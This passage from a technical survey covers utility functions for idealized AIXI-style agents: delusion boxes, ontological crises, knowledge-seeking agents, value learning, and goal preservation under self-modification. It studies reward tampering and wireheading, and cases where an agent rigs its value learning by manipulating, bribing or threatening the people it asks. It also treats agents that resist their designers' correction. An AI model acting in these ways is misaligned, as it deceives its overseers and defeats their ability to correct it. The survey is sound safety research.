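Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of its states. If they know something about it, as with the physical world, they can write specifications that the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the specification could include a name and address, a physical description and photographs. The agent follows a training utility until its model is good enough, then switches to its proper goal. If the designers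 know nothing about the environment, no model-based utility function is possible.

Hibbard doesn't describe how the matching works, and assumes that the agent has an algorithm for it. A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things at once, in which case the agent fails or goes on learning in the hope of a better match. He expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough to avoid this. That is plausible for John Smith and less so for "serious harm". It also gives up some of AIXI's generality, since AIXI is meant for the third situation, in which nobody knows anything about the environment beforehand. (Letting the agent infer its goal from evidence about people's wishes doesn't remove the difficulty, because it would first have to find the people.)

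Mennen's formula requires even more, because his $u$ must assign a value to every program that fits the history, including programs that contain no lamp and programs that compute the camera image by some shortcut without representing the lamp. If the designer gives every program without a recognisable lamp the same value, whatever the agent does, that value cancels out of every comparison between policies, and the agent acts as if it were certain to live in a world with a recognisable lamp. If most of the weight is on the programs without one, the agent's choices depend only on a small and perhaps unrepresentative group of programs.

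### When the model changes its basic concepts

Even a successful match may not last, because an agent that learns will replace its model with a better one, and the better model may not contain the things its goal refers to. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects an agent uses to describe the world. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

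The obvious remedy is a translation. Let $u_0$ be the utility function on the states of the old model. If $\varphi(s_0\mid s_1)$ is the probability that the new state $s_1$ corresponds to the old state $s_0$, the utility of a new state is

$$u_1(s_1)=\sum_{s_0}\varphi(s_0\mid s_1)\,u_0(s_0)$$

To find $\varphi$, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations between the states of the old and new models, one in each direction. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give a result as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and matched states should produce similar percepts. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and minimises the total.

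He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second place with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. The agent's new goal is the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

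This case was easy because the agent can see the place it wants to reach. If its goal had been the old third place, which looks the same as the second, the same translation would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place 0.496. The agent would then prefer an even gamble between full success and failure, worth 0.5, to the middle place. Nobody chose the value 0.496, which results from how the two models happen to line up.

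De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and percepts, and the calculation is infeasible for large models. He suggests that a programmer could write a utility function for one comprehensible ontology and have it translated to all the others before the agent starts running. AIXI would need this translation from the start, because every program in its mixture has its own internal states. An agent of Mennen's kind has to assign utilities to states in infinitely many ontologies at once for every decision.

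### Mistaking appearance for fact

A utility function that refers to the world removes the agent's motive for deceiving itself, but the agent can still be wrong about the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that his approach needs an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He points out that an agent with such a bad model has simpler and more serious problems than wireheading.

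Some errors in Hibbard's matching step are less obvious than the pistol. One parallels the two models of reward in the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. Suppose the specification for "lit lamp" consists of photographs. The agent's model contains a variable for the lamp and another for the image on the camera's sensor, and the photographs may match the image better. If the agent binds its goal to the image, its utility function again depends on the percept instead of the lamp, and the agent will put a photograph in front of the camera even if its model of the world is perfectly accurate.

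Choosing a single best model can also create a motive for avoiding evidence. Suppose an agent uses Hibbard's utility in AIXI's equation, where predictions come from $\xi$. The lamp is lit according to a model with weight 0.6 and dark according to one with weight 0.4, and checking uses no resources. If the agent doesn't check, its best model is the one in which the lamp is lit, and its utility is 1. If it checks, it has a 40% chance of finding the lamp dark, so its expected utility falls to 0.6. It therefore won't check. Hibbard allows the agent to predict with its best model alone, which removes this motive, but the agent is then certain that the lamp is lit and still has no reason to check. Under Mennen's average, the expected utility is 0.6 whether or not the agent checks, and checking becomes worthwhile if seeing that the lamp is dark would let the agent light it.

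### Percepts are the only evidence

Defenders of percept-based utility can point out that every agent, human or artificial, knows the world only through its percepts. Hibbard himself says that an agent can't calculate its utility from the actual state of its environment. The formulas bear this out. For a complete history, let $\bar u$ be the average of Mennen's utility over all the programs that fit it:

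$$\bar u(h_{1:m})=\frac{\sum_q u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Replacing $u(q,a_{1:m})$ with $\bar u(h_{1:m})$ leaves every action of Mennen's agent unchanged, so an agent that values the world always behaves like some agent that values whole histories. The function $\bar u$ depends on the prior weights as well as the designer's values. In the table, it is 8 after L and 9 after R.

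Defining utility over the world is still useful, because to write $\bar u$ directly, a designer would have to work out in advance what every possible history implies about the lamp. The history also includes the agent's actions. If the agent has programmed the delusion box to show a lit lamp, the image that follows is no evidence that the lamp is lit, and $\bar u$ accounts for this. A function of the percepts alone can't, because an agent that sees a real lit lamp without using the box has the same percepts. Percepts are an agent's only evidence about the world, which limits what it can know, but it can still care about the world itself. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them but concludes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy there.

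The better argument for percept-based utility is practical. As de Blanc acknowledges, the set of possible percept sequences is a fixed part of the agent's ontology, so a utility function on percepts needs no translation and can't stop referring to something. It also requires no matching and works in worlds the designer knows nothing about. De Blanc objects that builders care about what an agent does to its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An agent that can't reach its own sensors or the source of its rewards gains little from a model-based utility function and may lose a lot through a bad match. But if an agent is capable enough to control its percepts, the proxy fails however carefully the designer chose it. The exception is an agent that can't gain utility from faked percepts, such as Ring and Orseau's fourth agent, which seeks knowledge.

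## Making the utility function reward information

The utility of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent depends on how improbable its percepts were according to its own beliefs. The agent receives no rewards and has no goal in the outside world. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau presented it as an agent whose only aim is to explore its world completely. He argued there, and again in a 2014 paper of the same title, that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because a "teacher" has to define its tasks by giving rewards.

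### Three ways to score a percept

The version that Ring and Orseau analysed has the utility $u(h)=-\xi(h)$, the negative of the history's weight in the mixture. In a deterministic world, a low weight means that the agent has ruled out much of the mixture. Only the utility exactly $m$ cycles ahead counts. This makes the agent time inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's criterion, because the cycle that counts shifts one cycle later at every step.

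Later versions score each percept separately. *AIXIjs* lists three of them:

$$u_{\text{Square}}=-\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}=-\log_2\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

$$u_{\text{IG}}=\text{Ent}(w\mid h_{<t})-\text{Ent}(w\mid h_{1:t})$$

The square and Shannon utilities measure surprise. The third utility is the information gain, the amount by which the percept reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The entropy $\text{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2w_\nu$ measures that uncertainty in bits, where $w_\nu$ is the current weight of environment $\nu$.

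For example, suppose the agent predicts one percept with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Surprise depends only on these two numbers, but information gain also depends on why the agent assigns them. The agent might have one hypothesis, with weight 0.9, that is certain of the first percept and another, with weight 0.1, that is certain of the second. Or it might know that it is watching a random device that produces the two percepts in these proportions.

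| Utility | Percept predicted at 0.9 | Percept predicted at 0.1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.82 |
| Shannon | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Information gain, two hypotheses | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Information gain, known random device | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two hypotheses, either percept settles the question and removes all 0.47 bits of uncertainty. With the known device, neither percept teaches the agent anything. By Bayes' rule, the expected information gain is

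$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

with the history left out for brevity. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\nu$ from $\xi$, so the agent expects to learn something only where its hypotheses disagree. If all of them are deterministic, this expression equals the expected Shannon utility.

A single percept can have a negative information gain. If evidence reduces an agent's confidence in a hypothesis from 90% to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit. Scoring the divergence of the new weights from the old ones avoids this, because the divergence is never negative and has the same expectation. AIXI's universal prior requires a change like this, because its weights fall so slowly that its entropy is infinite, and the difference between two infinite entropies is undefined.

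### What happens with a fair coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. The first toss has an expected information gain of 0.31 bits. The first tails proves the coin is fair and brings the total information gain to exactly 1 bit, after which further tosses add no information.

The Shannon agent still gets 1 bit from every later toss, so a thousand tosses bring it about 1,000 bits. The square agent gets −0.5 per toss, which is better than the −1 it gets from a percept it is certain of. So both may keep tossing the coin while the rest of the world is unexplored. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains this by splitting the prediction $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\nu(e)$ into the agent's uncertainty, expressed by the weights $w_\nu$, and the noise in each environment, expressed by $\nu(e)$.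 Surprise depends on both, but learning can reduce only the agent's uncertainty.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, he said, it might stare at the static on a detuned television forever, which one could well call self-delusion.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

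Orseau proved that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments for a certain class of horizons, meaning that the gap between the value it achieves and the best achievable value approaches zero. AIXI has no such guarantee because it may stop exploring when exploration would mean giving up too much reward, a trade-off that a knowledge-seeking agent never faces.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) use information gain to extend the approach to noisy worlds. They show that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. This holds only if the prior and the horizon meet certain conditions and an optimal information-seeking policy exists. Even then, the agent may never identify its environment. *AIXIjs* gives the example of emeralds that are green now but will turn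 blue after next Tuesday, a hypothesis nobody can refute before then.

The agent also avoids traps it could never escape, because there is nothing left to learn in a trap where every action leads to the same percept. But it avoids them only because it would lose information, so it has no reason to avoid a disaster that leaves it free to keep exploring.

### Why faked percepts are worth little

Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own percepts. The delusion box argument makes this more exact. As before, let the true world have a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and all worlds with a box a combined weight of $2^{-20}$. If the agent programs the box to show pictures it chooses, every world with a box predicts those pictures, so they rule out none of these worlds. The probability of the history therefore never falls below $2^{-20}$,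 and the total surprise never exceeds 20 bits. By looking at the real world, the agent can bring the probability down towards $2^{-1000}$, which corresponds to 1,000 bits of surprise.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent may use the box occasionally but won't use it consistently. Their argument is about an agent that already knows its environment but still scores percepts by their improbability under $\xi$. They only expect the learning agent to behave similarly. The argument also depends on the box being deterministic. If the box generated random digits, each digit would add 3.32 bits of surprise, and 302 digits would add more than the whole real world. An agent that maximises information gain would have no use for the generator after learning how it worked.

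If the environment can overwrite the agent's program, the agent will try to protect it. But unlike a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box, this agent gains nothing from survival alone and has to keep finding things out.

Orseau suspected that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake. A utility function that refers to the lamp itself could be another, as long as the agent's model is accurate and the function is matched to the right part of that model. Hibbard objects on more practical grounds that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and discount are very specialised, and he wants a solution that also works for agents with other goals. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, but this is little help to a designer who wants an agent that keeps the lamp lit.

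### The AIXIjs gridworlds

John Aslanides tested small approximations of these agents in simulations that run in a web browser. The agent walks through a maze on a 10 × 10 grid and sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward in 75% of the cycles the agent spends there. Each agent had 50 runs of 200 cycles. It planned six cycles ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision.

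In one demonstration, a tile next to the starting position produced random percepts. The square and Shannon agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information-gain agent explored the maze normally.

A second experiment had no special noise tile, and it compared two sets of hypotheses. In the narrow set, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about the position of the dispenser. In the wide set, it has to learn about each tile separately. The table shows the average share of reachable tiles that the agents had visited by the end, with the standard deviation:

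| Agent | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

With the narrow set, the information-gain agent has nothing left to learn once it has located the dispenser, so all actions are equally good and it wanders at random. The other two agents stay on the dispenser, which is now the only source of noise. With the wide set, the information-gain agent still has reason to visit every tile. *AIXIjs* attributes the Shannon agent's poor result with the wide set to its unbounded utility, which leads the planner to pursue less and less probable percepts.

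These experiments illustrate the theory but do not test it, and one result remains unexplained. Because the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, the square and Shannon agents collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent with the same beliefs. In theory, no agent with those beliefs should expect more reward than the reward-seeker. Aslanides considered a weakness in the planner or a bug as explanations, but thought both unlikely.

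### The alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask whether agents that maximise such utilities perfectly would gather the most informative evidence. In their main example, a machine has a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection tells the agent at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but switches the display off. Play keeps the display running, with random colours and with digits that respond to the agent's buttons, but doesn't tell the agent whether the alarm will ring. The agent knows exactly how the display works and can hear the alarm in both modes.

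Viteri and colleagues call one policy better than another if its history can be used to produce a convincing version of the other's, but not the reverse. An agent that inspected can produce a convincing record of play by tossing coins for the display and copying down what the alarm did. An agent that played can't work out what inspection would have shown, because however long the alarm has been silent, it could still sound later. Any rule the agent uses to guess will be wrong at least half the time in some possible world, so inspection is strictly better.

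The Shannon and square agents nevertheless skip it, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The first percept is equally surprising in either mode because it has four equally likely values. After that, the running display adds 1 bit of surprise every other cycle, and the dark display adds none. An agent rewarded for percepts it has rarely seen also prefers to play if its horizon is at least 64 cycles. So does an agent rewarded for "empowerment", the influence its actions have on later percepts, because the buttons affect only a running display.

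The information-gain agent inspects for every discount factor below 1 and has no preference without a discount. The example's prior gives the alarm an even chance of never ringing and halves the probability with each further cycle of delay, so the total uncertainty is 2 bits. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately, and the alarm signal removes the rest over time. An agent that plays eventually gains the same 2 bits from the alarm signal alone. After ten silent checks, for example, it gives a later alarm a probability of only about 0.1%.

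Such an agent has learned nearly everything worth knowing, if the standard is average accuracy under the prior. Viteri and colleagues instead require accuracy in every possible world, including those in which the alarm rings very late. The two standards coincide if there are finitely many worlds, each with a positive prior probability. In that case, the undiscounted information-gain agent always prefers the policy that is better by Viteri and colleagues' standard.

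Other ways of rewarding a change of belief can fail even with finitely many worlds. In a second example, the agent can learn four random bits all at once, or three of them one after another and never the fourth. The totals without a discount are:

| Reward for each change in the weights | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
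| Hellinger (squared changes of the square roots) | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards favour learning less in more steps, and they still do so with any discount factor of 0.9 or more.

These results narrow some earlier claims. Orseau and colleagues had already seen that noise attracts the square and Shannon agents, and the alarm example shows that no choice of discount factor prevents this. Their theorem about untaken actions covers only actions still open to the agent from its current history, not opportunities it has already lost, such as the inspection. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every improvement, as they define it, but no program can compute it in general, and they don't claim that it works better in practice. All their results concern perfect maximisers, not how an agent would learn to be one.

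### Is knowledge an objective goal?

*AIXIjs* presents knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", and knowledge-seeking as a way to avoid arbitrary rewards. The qualification weakens the claim of objectivity considerably, because the prior affects which information the agent values most. Suppose the agent can look up either whether a pipe will burst, which it considers 10% likely, or the result of a coin toss. The first is worth 0.47 bits and the second 1 bit, so the agent looks up the coin toss. If its prior made a burst pipe 50% likely, it would be indifferent. Viteri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a machine reveals only one of two bits. No policy there is better than all the others, and any score that ranks them has to weight one bit against the other.

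The designer also chooses the utility formula and the discount. The formula determines whether a fair coin is worth watching, and the discount can determine whether the agent should inspect the machine at once. No percept can show that information is worth having, so by the test for value judgements, replacing the reward with information gain replaces one value judgement with another. However, the teacher no longer has to give rewards.

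The new utility function is also very narrow. It rewards only information, and it rewards information about a disease and about the arrangement of dust on a shelf equally. If the agent could learn slightly more about the pipe by bursting it than by reading the plumber's report, it would burst the pipe and flood the cellar.

A designer can avoid this extreme by making the agent seek information only as a means to reward. BayesExp follows the reward-maximising policy until the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, then seeks information for one effective horizon. Rewards still define its goal, but the designer has to choose how quickly the threshold falls towards zero, which determines how much reward the agent will risk to learn.

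## Letting the utility function be learned or changed

BayesExp seeks information to earn more reward, but an agent could also seek information about what its goal should be. The designers of the agents described so far specify a utility function, or at least the source of the rewards, before the agent starts, and it stays fixed after that. A designer who doesn't know the right utility function can instead let the agent learn it, and an agent that can change its own program may be able to replace its utility function.

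### Averaging over possible utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objects to reward as a goal for very capable agents because, like the AIXI with Bob's button, they would pursue the rewards instead of what people want from them.

Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, receives no rewards and maximises the expected utility of the complete history, as Heinisch's agent does. Its designer has to supply $u$ in full.

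Dewey's value learner is meant for a designer who can't do that. The designer supplies a set of candidate utility functions and a rule $P(u\mid h_{1:m})$, which gives the probability that $u$ is the right one after a complete history. The agent then maximises

$$V^\pi(h_{<t})=\sum_{h_{1:m}}P(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<t},\pi)\sum_u P(u\mid h_{1:m})\,u(h_{1:m})$$

Here $P(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<t},\pi)$ is the probability that the agent's beliefs give to a complete history if it follows the policy $\pi$. The agent scores each possible future with the probabilities of the candidates that would hold if that future came about. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a drone that can bring a sandwich to its customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone gives a probability of 0.6 to the utility function that assigns 1 to a delivery at home, and 0.4 to the one that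 assigns 1 to a delivery at work. If it flies off at once, it does best to go to the home, for an expected utility of 0.6. It can also send the customer a message first, and the reply is right 90% of the time:

| Reply | Probability of the reply | "Home" is right | "Work" is right | Best delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Home" | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.07 | Home, worth 0.93 |
| "Work" | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Work, worth 0.86 |

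Asking first has an expected utility of 0.9, so the drone would give up as much as 0.3 in utility to send the message. The drone needs no separate reward for asking, just as AIXI needs none for learning about its environment.

Once the designer has fixed the rule, the inner sum is simply a function of the history:

$$\bar u(h_{1:m})=\sum_u P(u\mid h_{1:m})\,u(h_{1:m})$$

A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a rather complicated utility function, $\bar u$, which stays fixed as the agent's beliefs about the candidates change.

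### What counts as evidence about a goal

Dewey claims that value learners can learn any utility function, provided that the designer gives them an idea of what counts as evidence about it. This condition matters because a candidate utility function predicts nothing until someone decides which percepts count in its favour. The agent's beliefs about its environment do yield predictions, which it can check against later percepts.

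Suppose the customer always replies "home" but tips only when the drone comes to the office. The drone could infer the utility function from the replies or from the tips. Both rules are compatible with everything the drone will ever see, but the first sends it to the home and the second to the office. The rule that links evidence to utility functions is therefore a value judgement by the same test as the reward was.

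The designer also has to choose the scale of each candidate utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the unit of a utility function, which is harmless when there is only one function, but here the agent adds several together. If the designer scores a correct delivery to the workplace as 2 instead of 1, a drone that can't ask will go to the workplace, because $0.4\times2$ is more than 0.6. The designer couldn't learn from the customer's replies which scale is right.

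### When the agent can steer what it learns

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows this with an example adapted from a comedy sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which function is correct, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

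A careless designer might let the agent judge its later actions by its present values. The agent currently values each cake and each death at 0.5. If it asks, it has an equal chance of baking one cake or causing three deaths, so asking is worth $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1.5=1$. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Dewey's formula avoids this mistake because it scores each future with the probabilities that hold in that future. Asking is then worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, so the agent asks.

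But suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves both probabilities at 0.5, so three deaths are still worth 1.5, and the agent again avoids the question, even under the improved formula. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would ask, and would even sacrifice some utility to hear "cake".

With real people, the agent would have subtler options. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask leading questions, and in extreme cases bribe or threaten them.

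His remedy imitates a rule about ordinary beliefs. If an agent reasons by Bayes' rule, the average of the probabilities it expects to hold tomorrow equals the probability it holds today. An agent that is sure it will be convinced tomorrow should be convinced already. Applied to goals, this means that for every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$E\bigl[P(u\mid a)\bigr]=P(u)$$

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn a lot from asking, but it can't choose an action that it knows in advance will shift its values in a particular direction. In the example, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" has to value only cake from the start.

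This condition turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without any advice it expects a utility of 1.5, because it will make three of whatever is easy and value each at 0.5. If somebody tells it that the right thing is the hard one, it will make only one, worth 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid this advice. Yet the advice favours neither cakes nor deaths on average, so both probabilities stay at 0.5 and the condition holds. Armstrong therefore requires the same equality given any fact $f$:

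$$E\bigl[P(u\mid f,a)\bigr]=P(u\mid f)$$

If the advice would convince the agent that deaths are right whenever cakes are easy, the agent must already believe this, so it gains nothing by refusing to hear the advice. It then has no reason to avoid free information about values or anything else. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent in general and suspects that the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful.

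### Goals that depend only on the environment

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) went on to say where the learned goal should come from. Their reward functions assign numbers to complete histories, so this report calls them utility functions. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker goal is easier to achieve and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1. A child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

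The temptation is strong enough to make the child act against both goals at once. If asking the mother lowers either utility function by 1, the child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have been better under both utility functions. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average of the utility functions it expects to learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never acts against all its possible goals at once, and that any riggable process leads an agent to do so under some relabelling of its utility functions.

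An agent can still benefit from manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal has a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. The process satisfies the first of the two equations but violates the second, because once the coin has landed heads, the goal depends entirely on whether the agent made the swap.

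What Armstrong and colleagues want is an uninfluenceable process, in which the right utility function depends only on the environment:

$$P(u\mid h_{1:m})=\sum_\nu P(u\mid\nu)\,P(\nu\mid h_{1:m})$$

The agent learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in. Its actions determine how much it finds out, but they can't change which environment it is in. The child's process works this way if its parents always agree, because the child then learns the same fact from either parent.

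They tested the difference in a small grid world, using a standard learning algorithm. The father stood one square from the agent's starting position and the mother two squares away on the other side, and they treated the mother's answer as correct. When the parents' answers were independent of each other, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a score of 5.2 but scored 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent with an uninfluenceable process walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither and took the banker's money. It calculated its score as 4.9, but its true score was −0.1, when 0.9 was available.

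Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened under a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent has to maximise whatever goal somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time, so it can write the message itself. If its goal is instead what somebody *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, its own message gives no evidence of what that goal is. In the grid world, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother.

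The designer still has to choose the default policy, and the mathematics doesn't rule out a strange choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, with a large enough set of environments, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to exactly the same behaviour. For the child whose parents answer independently, the counterpart assigns the average of the two goals to worlds where the parents disagree, and "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor" to the world where both say "banker". By this standard, a child who asks whichever parent is nearer is learning correctly, but about goals nobody intended. Being uninfluenceable is therefore useful only if $P(u\mid\nu)$ links worlds to goals in a reasonable way. For AIXI, somebody would have to define that link for every environment in the mixture, including those without recognisable parents.

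Preventing rigging also reduces flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance.

Armstrong's 2015 paper offers a rougher method that does allow later changes. When the agent receives a signal to replace $u$ with $v$, its utility becomes

$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)$$

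The arrows show whether the replacement succeeds or fails. Failure is possible because the signal goes through a random device that very rarely blocks it. If the agent expects 3 from $v$ after the change and would have expected 10 from $u$ without it, the formula subtracts 3 and adds 10. The agent expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the change or to hasten it. After the change, the two constants don't affect its choices, and it maximises $v$.

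Indifference has its own drawbacks. Before the change, the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for the slightest gain under $u$. It also has no reason to maintain the mechanism that receives signals to change its utility function, and it may build other agents without one.

### An agent that can rewrite its own goal

In the approaches described so far, the designers decide when and how the goal may change. An agent that can modify its own program could change its goal without them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that it would not want to, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates value.

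In their model, each action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent will use in the next cycle. (They also cover agents that choose their next policy directly.) The agent's current function is $u_t$, and it discounts geometrically. There are then three ways to value the future:

| Agent | Expected sum that it maximises | Assumption about its later actions |
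|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})$ | Its current policy chooses them |
| Ignorant | $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_{1:k})$ | Its current policy chooses them |
| Realistic | $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_{1:k})$ | The policy in force at the time chooses them |

The hedonistic agent judges each future cycle by the utility function it will have selected by then. The other two agents judge the whole future by their current utility function. Of these two, only the realistic agent predicts that a version of itself with a different goal will behave differently.

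Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for each cycle in which a lamp is lit, and it can keep the lamp lit at most 90% of the time. With $\gamma=0.95$, the weights of the present and all future cycles sum to 20. The agent can now switch to a utility function that is always 1. After the switch it would have no reason to look after the lamp, so we assume the lamp stays dark from the next cycle on.

| Agent | Value of keeping the old function | Value of switching | Choice |
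|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 18 | 20 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 18 | 18 | Either |
| Realistic | 18 | 0.9 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to switch to a utility function that is 1 whatever happens, since this achieves $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value any policy can have. This remains true if the agent correctly predicts how its later versions will act. At worst, it would then act only to survive and keep receiving maximum utility, and it could be hard to stop.

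An ignorant agent assigns the same value to actions that differ only in how they modify the agent. It has no incentive to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and may therefore damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think designs that treat the agent as separate from its environment, as AIXI's does, will typically be ignorant in this sense.

A realistic agent makes only harmless changes. If its first policy is optimal, then in every later cycle the policy in force picks an action as good by the original utility function $u_1$ as the one the first policy would have picked. Selecting a successor that would act badly after some possible percept has a lower expected utility than carrying on unchanged, because that percept has a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore won't select such a successor, and the same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent may still rewrite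 itself, for instance to compute the same decisions faster.

Hibbard had already proved that a self-modifying agent never changes its policy if it does so only for a strict improvement. His result depends largely on the agent keeping its current policy when another is equally good, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this rule would protect even an ignorant agent. Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

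### What the preservation theorem assumes

The theorem that rational agents keep their goals has several limits. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, which Everitt and colleagues regard as the next assumption to relax. It also assumes that only the agent can modify itself, so it doesn't cover changes made by other people or by an environment that overwrites the agent's program. Neither the agent's utility functions nor the percepts it expects may depend on the modifications as such. The agent's belief must make every percept possible, with probabilities that add up to 1, and AIXI's mixture $\xi$ fails the second requirement. The theorem holds only for histories that the agent reaches, so a later version might contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

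The geometric discount matters too, because it makes the agent time consistent. The earlier agent that looks only two cycles ahead keeps postponing a growing reward. A realistic version of it would foresee in cycle 1 that its next self will also wait. It could get 2/3 by rewriting that self to collect the reward in cycle 2, so it has a good reason to change how it values the future.

None of this stops an agent from learning about the world. Hibbard explains that an agent finds a better predictive model by looking back at its history, which the formulas already allow for, and that it can't judge such a model by looking ahead with its present one. The theorem also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its percepts. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a command that sets its own utility to 1. A realistic program won't use the command, since its later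 self would then play worse chess, but it may still interfere with the software that reports who won.

### When the original utility function was wrong

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function $u_1$, which assumes that $u_1$ is right. If it is wrong, the realistic agent's tendency to preserve it becomes a fault, because the agent will resist any attempt by its designers to correct it. The agent may also remove useful features that lower its expected utility. For example, designers sometimes make an agent take random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world, and a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them.

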